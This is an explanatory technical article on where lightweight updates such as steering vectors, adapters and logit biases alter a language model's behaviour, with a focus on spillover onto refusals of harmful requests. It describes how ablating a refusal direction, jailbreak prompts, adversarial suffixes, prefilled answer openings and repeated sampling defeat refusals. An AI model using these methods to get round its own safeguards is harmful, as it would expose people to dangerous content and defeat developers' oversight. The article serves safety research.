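# Where in a Language Model a Small Update Can Change Behaviour Without Weakening Safety

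## The places where a model can be changed, and how spillover is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Afterwards, people often want to change one thing about the model, such as its tone, a habit of refusing harmless questions, or an outdated fact. Retraining all the weights to do this is expensive. A lightweight update makes the change using far fewer numbers than there are weights, such as a single vector or a small matrix.

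Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and refusal depends on the same network as tone and facts, so an update aimed at one behaviour can disturb another. Spillover is any unintended change in behaviour, and the worrying kinds affect refusals of harmful requests, moral and political judgments, or honesty. Researchers do not yet fully know how much spillover depends on where in the network they make the change. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and few studies compare several places under the same conditions.

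### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first look up each input token in a table, the embedding, to get a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, which many of these studies use, the vector has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each adds to the stream twice. The attention part gathers information from the current and earlier positions and adds its result. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately, adds a second result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps this way, leaving out the normalisation that real models apply before each part:

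x̃ = x + Attention(x at this and all earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a change made at layer 10 affects layers 11 to 32. It reaches them directly, as part of the sum, and indirectly, through what those layers compute from the altered vector.

After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, the last matrix, then turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in this model's vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program samples a token from those probabilities or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token.

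In a chat model, the user's request sits inside a chat template, a few extra tokens that mark where the request ends and the answer begins. The model computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token, so much research on refusal focuses on that position.

### Four kinds of lightweight update

A logit correction adds a vector δ to the model's final logits z, so that softmax receives z + δ, and leaves every layer unchanged. The vector can be the same for every prompt, which gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, or a small auxiliary model can compute it at each step. No layer processes the corrected logits for the current token, but the correction still affects the rest of the answer because the chosen token becomes input for the next step. It may therefore influence refusals, which usually become apparent early in an answer. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve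 Alignment* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) estimates refusal from the probabilities of a handful of tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", over the first four tokens of an answer.

A steering vector is a fixed vector v added to a model's activations while it runs. At a chosen layer, the residual-stream activation h becomes h + αv, usually at every token position, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the behaviour in the opposite direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, build v with a common method called contrastive activation addition. They run the model on multiple-choice questions that end in either the answer letter showing a trait or the letter showing its opposite, record the activation at that letter, and average the differences between the two. The weights don't change, so removing v restores the original model.

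An adapter changes what the layers compute. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, and training adjusts only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The added output BAx depends on the input x, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount for every input. Developers usually attach adapters to several matrices in every layer.

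A knowledge edit also changes weights, but only a few, to replace one stored fact. The usual approach treats an MLP matrix as a lookup table that takes a vector representing a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns a vector carrying its properties. The editing method computes a change to the matrix that maps this input to a new output while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. In its simplest form, the change is a product of two vectors, ukᵀ, which has an effect only to the extent that the input resembles k.

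| Update | Where it acts | Change | Numbers needed in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit correction | after the unembedding | z → z + δ | 128,256 for a fixed δ |
| Steering vector | residual stream, often at one layer | h → h + αv | 4,096 |
| Adapter | weight matrices, usually in many layers | W → W + BA | 65,536 per 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8 |
| Knowledge edit | MLP matrix in one or a few layers | W → W + ukᵀ | 18,432 for one matrix |

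The number of values in an update is a poor guide to its effect. The steering vector is the smallest entry in the table, yet a single vector of that size is enough to switch off most of a model's refusals.

### How a model represents refusal

Arditi and colleagues established this in 2024. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the request. For each layer and each of those positions they took the difference of the two averages:

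r = (1/N) Σ h(harmful prompt) − (1/M) Σ h(harmless prompt)

N and M are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. The calculation gives one candidate vector per layer and position. The refusal direction is the candidate that best turned refusal on and off on held-out prompts while changing little else.

They used r in two ways. Adding it to the activations at its own layer made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Directional ablation instead removes the part of each activation h that points along r. It replaces h with h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) at every layer and position, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The same removal can be made by changing the weights. Across 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablation made the models answer requests they had refused. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen 72B answered 8.5% before ablation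 and 78.0% after it. Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% after ablation when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but only 22.6% with its default one, so something other than that direction could still suppress harmful answers.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed why orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Removing a direction v from an activation doesn't change its component along an orthogonal direction r at that layer, but the next layers compute non-linear functions of the altered activation, which can change how much of r their output contains. They therefore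 adopted a stricter criterion for independence, under which ablating one direction must not change the activations' component along the other at any layer. Several refusal directions met this criterion. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the standard direction.

This mostly does not contradict the single-direction result. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measured how many dimensions are needed to both induce and suppress refusal. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one was enough, though several different single directions worked about equally well. When the models refused because the prompt had ordered them to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues,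 2026) extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of them was only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion, and mainly the style of the refusal differed. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. An update that adds a steering vector at right angles to the standard refusal direction may still weaken refusal.

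Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the request, prompts cluster by whether they are harmful, and at the last token of the template they cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. As a causal test, the researchers took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely aligned around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. A vector added at mid-depth and one added late may therefore interfere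 with different things, even if both overlap equally with a single refusal direction.

An update can break the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, while leaving the recognition intact. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of eight chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the frozen classifiers to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data, most with rank-16 adapters. At the request's last token, the classifiers worked as well as before in every version, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the chat template's last token, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two kinds of request. The classifiers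 show only that the activations carry this information, which the model may not use. Still, the result is evidence against these models having simply forgotten what is harmful.

### Measuring refusal

Harmful compliance means answering a harmful request that the model should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak prompt, that the model answers. A jailbreak prompt is text designed to get around refusals, such as an instruction never to apologise or decline, or to begin the answer with a given cheerful sentence. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and Li and colleagues call its frequency the false refusal rate. The two rates should be reported together, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request.

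Studies differ in how they decide whether a model has complied with a request. The crudest method searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as compliance, so a deflection or gibberish can count as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues point out that this method does not measure whether the reply is coherent or harmful, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Cao and colleagues had two language models sort replies into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and counted only compliance. Because of these differences, absolute attack success rates are seldom comparable between papers. It is safer to compare the change from each study's own unmodified model, though that also depends on the judge, the prompts and the strength of the update.

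### Three tests of whether an update is specific

An update is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves other behaviour unchanged. People who edit facts in models have long required this, and they call it locality. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, divide the requirement into three parts for steering, and these apply equally well to the other kinds of update.

1. General specificity: the model keeps unrelated abilities, such as fluent writing, general knowledge and arithmetic.
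2. Control specificity: the model still refuses plain harmful requests.
3. Robust specificity: the model still refuses harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts.

For each test, they subtract the original model's score from the updated model's, so a large negative number means damage. Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks they surveyed, two had checked the second property and none had checked the third.

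A model can pass the first test and still fail the second. The ablated Qwen 72B that answered 78% of harmful requests lost 0.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and gained 0.8 on grade-school mathematics problems, so it would have passed an evaluation limited to abilities.

The second and third tests can give different results because some requests score further above the threshold for refusal than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever its activation has a component above 5 along the refusal direction. A plain request for bomb-making instructions scores 12, while the same request inside a jailbreak prompt scores 6, so the model barely refuses it. An update then lowers every score by 2. The model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 10, but the jailbreak version drops to 4 and the model answers it. A test made only of plain requests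 would miss this loss of protection.

Real refusal has no single threshold, but measurements are consistent with this picture. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters optimised to defeat refusal, lowered the component along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé plotted activations in Qwen-2.5-7B and found that harmful requests with jailbreak text lay close to harmless ones, so a vector trained to make the model more willing in that region will act on both. In their experiments, the models still refused most plain harmful requests, but all four became less resistant to jailbreaks. Li and colleagues steered six models towards character traits. Attack success usually changed by less than 15 points on plain requests, but for some traits it changed by more than 30 under simple jailbreak templates.

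The third test also needs more than one type of jailbreak, because an update could leave a model resistant to one type and vulnerable to another. Chua and colleagues compared three types in Llama-3.1-8B. A role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, automatically reworded requests did the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both.

### Why values need their own tests

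All three tests measure what a model can do and what it refuses to do. Models don't normally refuse to say whether someone in a short story acted wrongly, or whether they agree with an opinion on taxes. A model's answers to such questions could therefore change a lot while it still refused every harmful request, and the change would not show up in any attack success rate.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) scores moral judgments and political answers separately. The moral test uses short dilemmas with a labelled right answer, so it can detect a decline. The political test asks the model to agree with left- or right-leaning statements and reports only the shift from the unmodified model, since no position counts as correct. The two scores do not always change together, and the effects vary by model. Removing the refusal direction had a negligible effect on moral judgments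 in Qwen-2.5-7B but damaged them severely in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors meant to reduce invented facts moved political answers to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B.

Honesty is harder to separate from refusal. It is usually tested with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. This was the only benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction consistently lowered accuracy, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They note that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models refuse, so some of the drop may reflect changed refusal behaviour. The size of the drop also depends on how the direction is found. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to leave behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged, and with these the drop was 40% smaller on average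 than with the averaged direction. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with a trained direction and to 52.8 with the averaged one.

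## When a weight change and an activation change are the same edit

An adapter changes weights and a steering vector changes activations, but a layer passes only its activations to the rest of the network. If the two edits produce the same activations at the same layer, at every token position, the rest of the network computes the same thing and the spillover is the same, including any effect on whether the model refuses.

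### From adapter to steering vector

Since (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx, an adapter shifts a matrix's output by BAx, just as a steering vector shifts it by αv, except that BAx depends on the input. The link is easiest to see at rank 1, where B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ:

BAx = b(aᵀx)

The dot product aᵀx is one number, so the shift always lies along b, and the input controls only its size and sign. Suppose b = (−0.5, 1) and a = (0.5, 0). The inputs (2, 1) and (2, −3) both give aᵀx = 1, so the adapter adds (−0.5, 1) to both outputs, as a steering vector would. The input (0.2, 1) gives 0.1, so the adapter adds only (−0.05, 0.1). If aᵀx were the same on every input, the adapter would be a steering vector. At rank 8, the shift is a sum of eight such terms, so its direction can also vary with the input.

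The conversion also works in reverse. Adding v to the input of a matrix W changes its output from Wx to Wx + Wv, which is the same as giving W a constant bias. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) has a more general theorem for corrections that depend on the input. If the network behaves linearly near the current activation, such a correction equals a restricted low-rank weight update plus a bias.

Some trained adapters come close to the constant case. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. They collected the vectors that an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity near 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was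 mostly adding multiples of one direction. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both generalised poorly.

Other adapters lose much of their effect when reduced to constants. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiplied an adapter by a strength s, took the derivative of a layer's activation with respect to s at zero, and averaged it over many prompts to get a steering vector. They tested it on three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the requested styles 89.4% of the time with adapters in all layers and 76.4% with the derived vectors in all layers. In Mistral-7B the figures were 76.7% and 32.6%. How much an adapter depends on its input therefore varies a lot between models and can't be predicted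 from the formula alone.

### Using the equivalence to choose a place

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask where an activation change can best imitate ordinary fine-tuning. They start from the kind of MLP that most current models use:

GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The paper compares a small change to the input h with small changes to the three matrices W_g, W_u and W_d, ignoring products of small changes. Shifting the input affects the output through W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Fine-tuning has matching terms, ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h, plus a third, ΔW_d m, where m is the vector that W_d multiplies. A shift before the MLP has no term matching ΔW_d m, but a shift after the MLP can supply it.

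They make the change even later, after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the block's output, so a correction computed from the MLP's output alone would miss part of what fine-tuning does.

Their version of steering is broader than adding a fixed vector. It is an adapter on the residual stream that changes h to h + W₂φ(W₁h) at every layer, where W₁ and W₂ are small trained matrices and φ is optional. At rank 8, it trained about 0.04% of the parameters and came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks of reading, common sense, mathematics and long inputs. Standard LoRA, with roughly ten times as many trained parameters, did worse than the adapter in the two 1-billion-parameter models but better in Qwen 3 4B.

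The experiments also tested how much input-dependence matters when the edit stays in the same place. Replacing the small matrices with one fixed vector per layer widened the average gap to full fine-tuning from 0.2 to 2.6 points in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.7 to 4.7 in Gemma-3-1B. This replacement also reduced the number of trained values, so the loss of input-dependence may not account for the whole difference.

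Even a flexible change after the block differs from a weight change. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where F is the MLP's contribution. Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix can reweight F(x) without changing x, whereas a change after the block acts on the sum and can't easily separate the two terms. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence is local and may fail for large changes. They edited every layer, so their results don't separate the benefit of where they edited within the block from the benefit of editing all the blocks. They measured accuracy but did not study side effects in depth, and none of their benchmarks tests refusal.

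### Preference and utility on one scale

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight changes, adapters and steering vectors into a single formula, with the input h and bias b:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

An adapter sets ΔW = BA and leaves the bias unchanged, while a steering vector changes only the bias. The researchers use the multipliers m₁ and m₂ to scale every kind of update, then compare the resulting curves.

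To measure the effect, they take a prompt and two prepared answers, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. Call the model's probabilities for these answers P₊ and P₋. Then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures how strongly the model favours one of the two sensible answers over the other. Utility measures how likely it is to give either of them rather than other text, such as gibberish. Suppose, for illustration, that P₊ = 0.3 and P₋ = 0.1, which gives a preference of 1.1 and a utility of −0.4. A strong update then changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01. Preference doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to −2.2 because the model now puts 90% of its probability on other text.

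The researchers tested the three kinds of update at one layer each in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with concepts that included psychopathy and power-seeking. The curves had similar shapes for all three. Preference rose almost linearly while the multiplier was small, then flattened. Utility was highest near a multiplier of zero and fell in both directions. To explain this, they suppose that normal activations lie near a limited region and that later layers process activations outside it poorly. Their fitted curves had R² above 0.95 in most settings, but each curve has several adjustable parameters on each side of zero, so the close fit is only weak evidence for that explanation.

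How an update was obtained mattered more than its form. Judges scored Gemma's answers on a set of everyday concepts from 0 to 2 for a combination of concept, instruction-following and fluency. With the researchers' training method, a steering vector scored 1.65, an adapter 1.64 and a direct weight change 1.62. A steering vector made by averaging activation differences scored only 1.06. A study that compares a trained adapter with an averaged vector may therefore be measuring the benefit of training.

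Neither high utility nor a high score on an ability test shows that a model still refuses harmful requests. Xu and colleagues say their work leaves safety-critical content "largely unexplored". They measured whether an update meant to produce power-seeking answers could do so, which doesn't show whether an update meant for something else would produce them by accident.

### Which later computation an edit can reach

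Both frameworks treat an edit as a shift at a particular point in the network. The same shift at another point can have a different effect, because a different amount of computation follows it.

An edit in the middle of the network can spread in two ways, which *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) calls vertical and horizontal. Vertically, it passes through every later layer at the same token. Horizontally, it affects later tokens through attention. At each layer, attention computes a key and a value from each token's activation. How closely a later token's query vector matches each key determines how much of the corresponding value that token receives. The program stores the keys and values for reuse, so an edit that changes them can influence the rest of the conversation.

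An edit after the last layer doesn't change the stored keys and values, because no attention layer follows it. It can affect later computation only through the sampled token.

| Edit in a 32-layer model | Layers that process it at the same token | Layers whose stored keys and values it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector after layer 15 | 16 to 32 | 16 to 32 |
| Steering vector after layer 31 | 32 | 32 |
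| Steering vector after layer 32 | none | none |
| Logit correction | none | none |
| Adapters in every layer | all | all |
| Knowledge edit in the MLP of layer 5 | 6 to 32 | 6 to 32 |

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, isolated the horizontal route. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a fixed first exchange and added a vector for a concept, such as death or music, at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed it. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the vector, so only the stored keys and values could carry the difference. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. In some conditions the injection also shifted answers to commonly misunderstood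 questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. A test that used only easy factual questions would have missed this, because those answers barely changed.

A brief edit can also have lasting effects on the behaviour it targets. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models only around the end of the prompt, sometimes at a single token. Across five tasks, this often gave much of the control achieved by steering every token, and it did less damage to general abilities. The altered keys and values and the tokens already generated can both prolong the effect after steering stops.

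Adding the same steering vector to every prompt can still change the answer on only some of them, because of how later layers process it. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector that made Gemma choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger, even though they added the same vector every time. When they restored the last token's original queries in the later layers, the effect disappeared. The vector had probably changed what that token attended to, so that the token took in information from the trigger.

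The layer also affects how much an edit can achieve. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at a time at different layers, using the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. It worked largely by making the answer begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier did better, mainly because the final MLP could process it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

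An edit's power does not simply decline with depth, however. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found the strongest steering effects mostly in the middle layers of three 32-layer models, but later in Qwen2.5. Having more layers after an edit may also help the model undo it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests this as a possible reason Llama-3.3-70B recovered more visibly from steering at layer 33 than at layer 50. However, the researchers chose layer 33 partly because it gave clearer results.

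### A toy example

Suppose a model's state is two numbers, (h1, h2). The first measures how harmful the request looks, and the second measures how friendly the answer should sound. For one harmful request, the state is (1.2, 0). A later layer adds 10 × max(0, h1 − 1) to the refusal score, which gives 10 × 0.2 = 2 points.

A developer who wants a friendlier model adds the vector (−0.5, 1), which mostly raises friendliness but also lowers h1 a little. If the developer adds it before the later layer, the state becomes (0.7, 1). Since h1 is now below the threshold of 1, the layer no longer adds its 2 points of refusal. If the developer adds it after that layer, the 2 points remain, because the layer has already added them based on h1 = 1.2.

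This assumes that the refusal token's score does not also depend directly on h1. If the unembedding added 1 × h1 to that score, the late edit would lower it by 0.5, still much less than the early edit does. The late edit could also make the model comply without changing the refusal score, by raising another token's score. If the token "Sure" scored 3 × h2, its score would rise from 0 to 3, above the refusal token's score of 2. When computing the next token, the layers would receive "Sure" as input, but they would still run without the edit and could turn the answer back into a refusal.

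The rank-one adapter from earlier would do the same damage as the early vector whenever aᵀx = 1. When aᵀx = 0.1, it would move the state only to (1.15, 0.1) and leave 1.5 of the 2 refusal points. On a harmless request with h1 = 0.4, the layer adds no refusal points with or without these edits, so a test on harmless requests would not reveal the damage.

The example suggests that edits in later layers have fewer ways to affect unintended behaviour, but are also less able to change the intended behaviour. A fair test of this prediction against the cases must compare edits that change the intended behaviour by the same amount, because a late edit that does very little will look safe regardless of what else it could affect.

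## Correcting behaviour at the output layer

The simplest edit after the model's last layer is to add a fixed bonus or penalty to the logit of each token in the vocabulary at every step of every answer. Several companies that host models already accept a list of these adjustments from their customers.

### One bias for every prompt

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn this list, δ, without seeing the model's weights. The model answers each training question many times, a program marks the answers, and tokens get credit for appearing in good answers. Common tokens would get the most credit simply because they appear often, so the method divides each credit by the probability the model gave the token at that point.

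The derivation starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to raise the average reward r without moving far from the original model:

maximise E[r] − τ · KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ, and τ sets the price of a difference. For a prompt x and the tokens written so far (the prefix), the best correction to the logit of token y is log Z(x, prefix, y). Here Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over all the ways the original model might finish the answer after choosing y. This ideal correction can differ at every step. A fixed δ matches it exactly if, for every prompt and prefix,

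log Z(x, prefix, y) = δ(y) + c(x, prefix)

The term c has no effect, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The condition therefore requires the advantage of one token over another to be the same in every context. That may be roughly true of formatting habits, such as ending an answer promptly, but it is false of refusals. "Sorry" is a better opening than "Sure" when a user asks how to build a bomb, but a worse one when a user asks how to bake a cake.

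When the condition holds only approximately, with an error of at most ε, Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement. For a reward of 0 or 1 and answers of T tokens, the gain is at least

V(1 − e^(−1/τ)) − ε√(T/8)

where V is the average variance of the reward among answers to the same question. The bound is weak for long answers. V can't exceed 0.25, so at 1,024 tokens ε would have to be below about 0.02 before the formula guaranteed any gain.

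The gains were modest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned bias raised accuracy on 5,000 competition problems from MATH from 30.30% to 33.14%. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 33.89% to 34.80%, which is within the margin of error. The GPQA test of graduate-level science had only 45 questions, so the rise from 22.20% to 28.90% means the model answered 13 correctly instead of 10. When trained with a reward for brevity instead, the bias shortened Llama's answers to MATH problems from an average of 941 tokens to 864 but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B.

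Cohen and colleagues did not test refusals or any other safety behaviour, which they leave to future work. However, their accuracy bias lowered the probability of a group of polite filler words that includes "sorry", and raised that of a group of ordinary words that includes "The". In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which examines answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, "The" is the most common first token when Llama-3.1-8B doesn't refuse. A bias learned only for correct answers may therefore push the model slightly away from refusal. The average shift in each group was only about 7%, and Cohen and colleagues measured it in solutions to benchmark problems, where the model has little reason to refuse.

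### How a fixed bias changes refusals

Suppose that the answer to a harmful prompt will begin either with "Sorry", which has a logit of 3, or with "Sure", which has a logit of 1. The probability of refusal is

e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88

A developer who wants the model to refuse fewer harmless questions adds a bias of +3 to "Sure". Its logit rises to 4, and the probability of refusing the harmful prompt falls to e³ / (e³ + e⁴) = 0.27. The same bias applies to every other prompt:

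| Prompt (invented logits) | Logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Harmless question with alarming words | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary harmless question | 0 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

With two possible tokens, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of refusal. The bias lowers these log-odds by 3 on every prompt, so it can't change which prompts the model is most likely to refuse. If the model is more likely to refuse some harmless question than some harmful one, any fixed bias large enough to make it answer the first will also make it answer the second.

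Refusals can begin with different words. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures the tendency to refuse by comparing eight refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here". For each set, it sums the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm. Subtracting the compliance result from the refusal result gives the log-odds of a refusal token against a compliance token. Adding a bias of 3 to every compliance token's logit lowers these log-odds by 3, whatever the prompt.

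Raising the sampling temperature also changes the logits in the same way on every prompt, and its effect on refusals is better documented. A temperature of 2 halves every logit, so logits of 3 for refusing and 1 for answering become 1.5 and 0.5, and the chance of refusal drops from 0.88 to 0.73. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and sampled new answers at a temperature of 2. On average the models still refused 91.9% of the time, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9%. Repeated sampling got past more refusals, with at least one coherent answer in ten samples for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not every answer was harmful.

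In their remedy, the program first checks whether the greedy answer begins like a refusal. If it does, the program returns that answer, and otherwise it samples at the high temperature as before. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%.

Pushing every prompt towards refusal can make a model refuse harmless requests too. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), the researchers made a Llama-3.1-8B agent start every reply with "I can't", which is equivalent to adding a very large bias towards those first tokens. The agent then refused all the harmful tasks in one web-browsing benchmark, but also many harmless tasks in two others.

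### Why a refusal can hinge on its first tokens

All of this assumes that the opening of an answer largely decides the rest, which is true of many chat models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people rarely go on to give instructions after such an opening.

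Conversely, when Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations from the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over half.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training tends to produce this pattern because later tokens in a refusal are easy to predict. Safety training raises the probability of each token in an example refusal. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 90 times larger for a token at 0.1 than for one at 0.99. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", even the base model assigns a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so most of the training signal falls on the opening.

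To check this, Lyu and colleagues measured how well two Llama base models predicted refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The probability the models assigned to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed much higher. But it settled at around 0.5, while the proof assumes that it approaches 1. The theory therefore explains why training concentrates on the opening, but it doesn't show that the model learns nothing from later tokens.

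Qi and colleagues suggest a further reason. People seldom write training examples in which a refusal follows half a harmful answer. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also rarely starts a harmful answer during reinforcement learning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

The first token of a response reflects a preference that already exists in earlier layers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, describe safety training as teaching a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. They compared a model's activations on a harmful request alone with those on the same request followed by the start of a refusal or of a helpful answer. The activations on the request alone were closer to the refusal version in safety-trained Llama models, and closer to the helpful version in models without safety training. The preference was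 clear at every layer of the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Kim caution that their hypothesis requires this pattern but isn't proved by it. If they are right, a logit correction can override the choice at one token without changing the preference behind it.

Some models depend less on their opening words. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are another exception. In *First Token Matters* (2026), their last layers favoured openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" even when the model went on to refuse. Changing the first token of such a model may have little effect on whether it refuses.

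### HeadEdit: a correction that varies with the prompt

A fixed bias is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so a better correction has to depend on the prompt. One way to do this is to run the model twice at each step. To reduce over-refusal, *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) computes the next-token probabilities with and without a system prompt that strongly encourages refusal. The difference shows which tokens lead towards refusal at that point in the answer.

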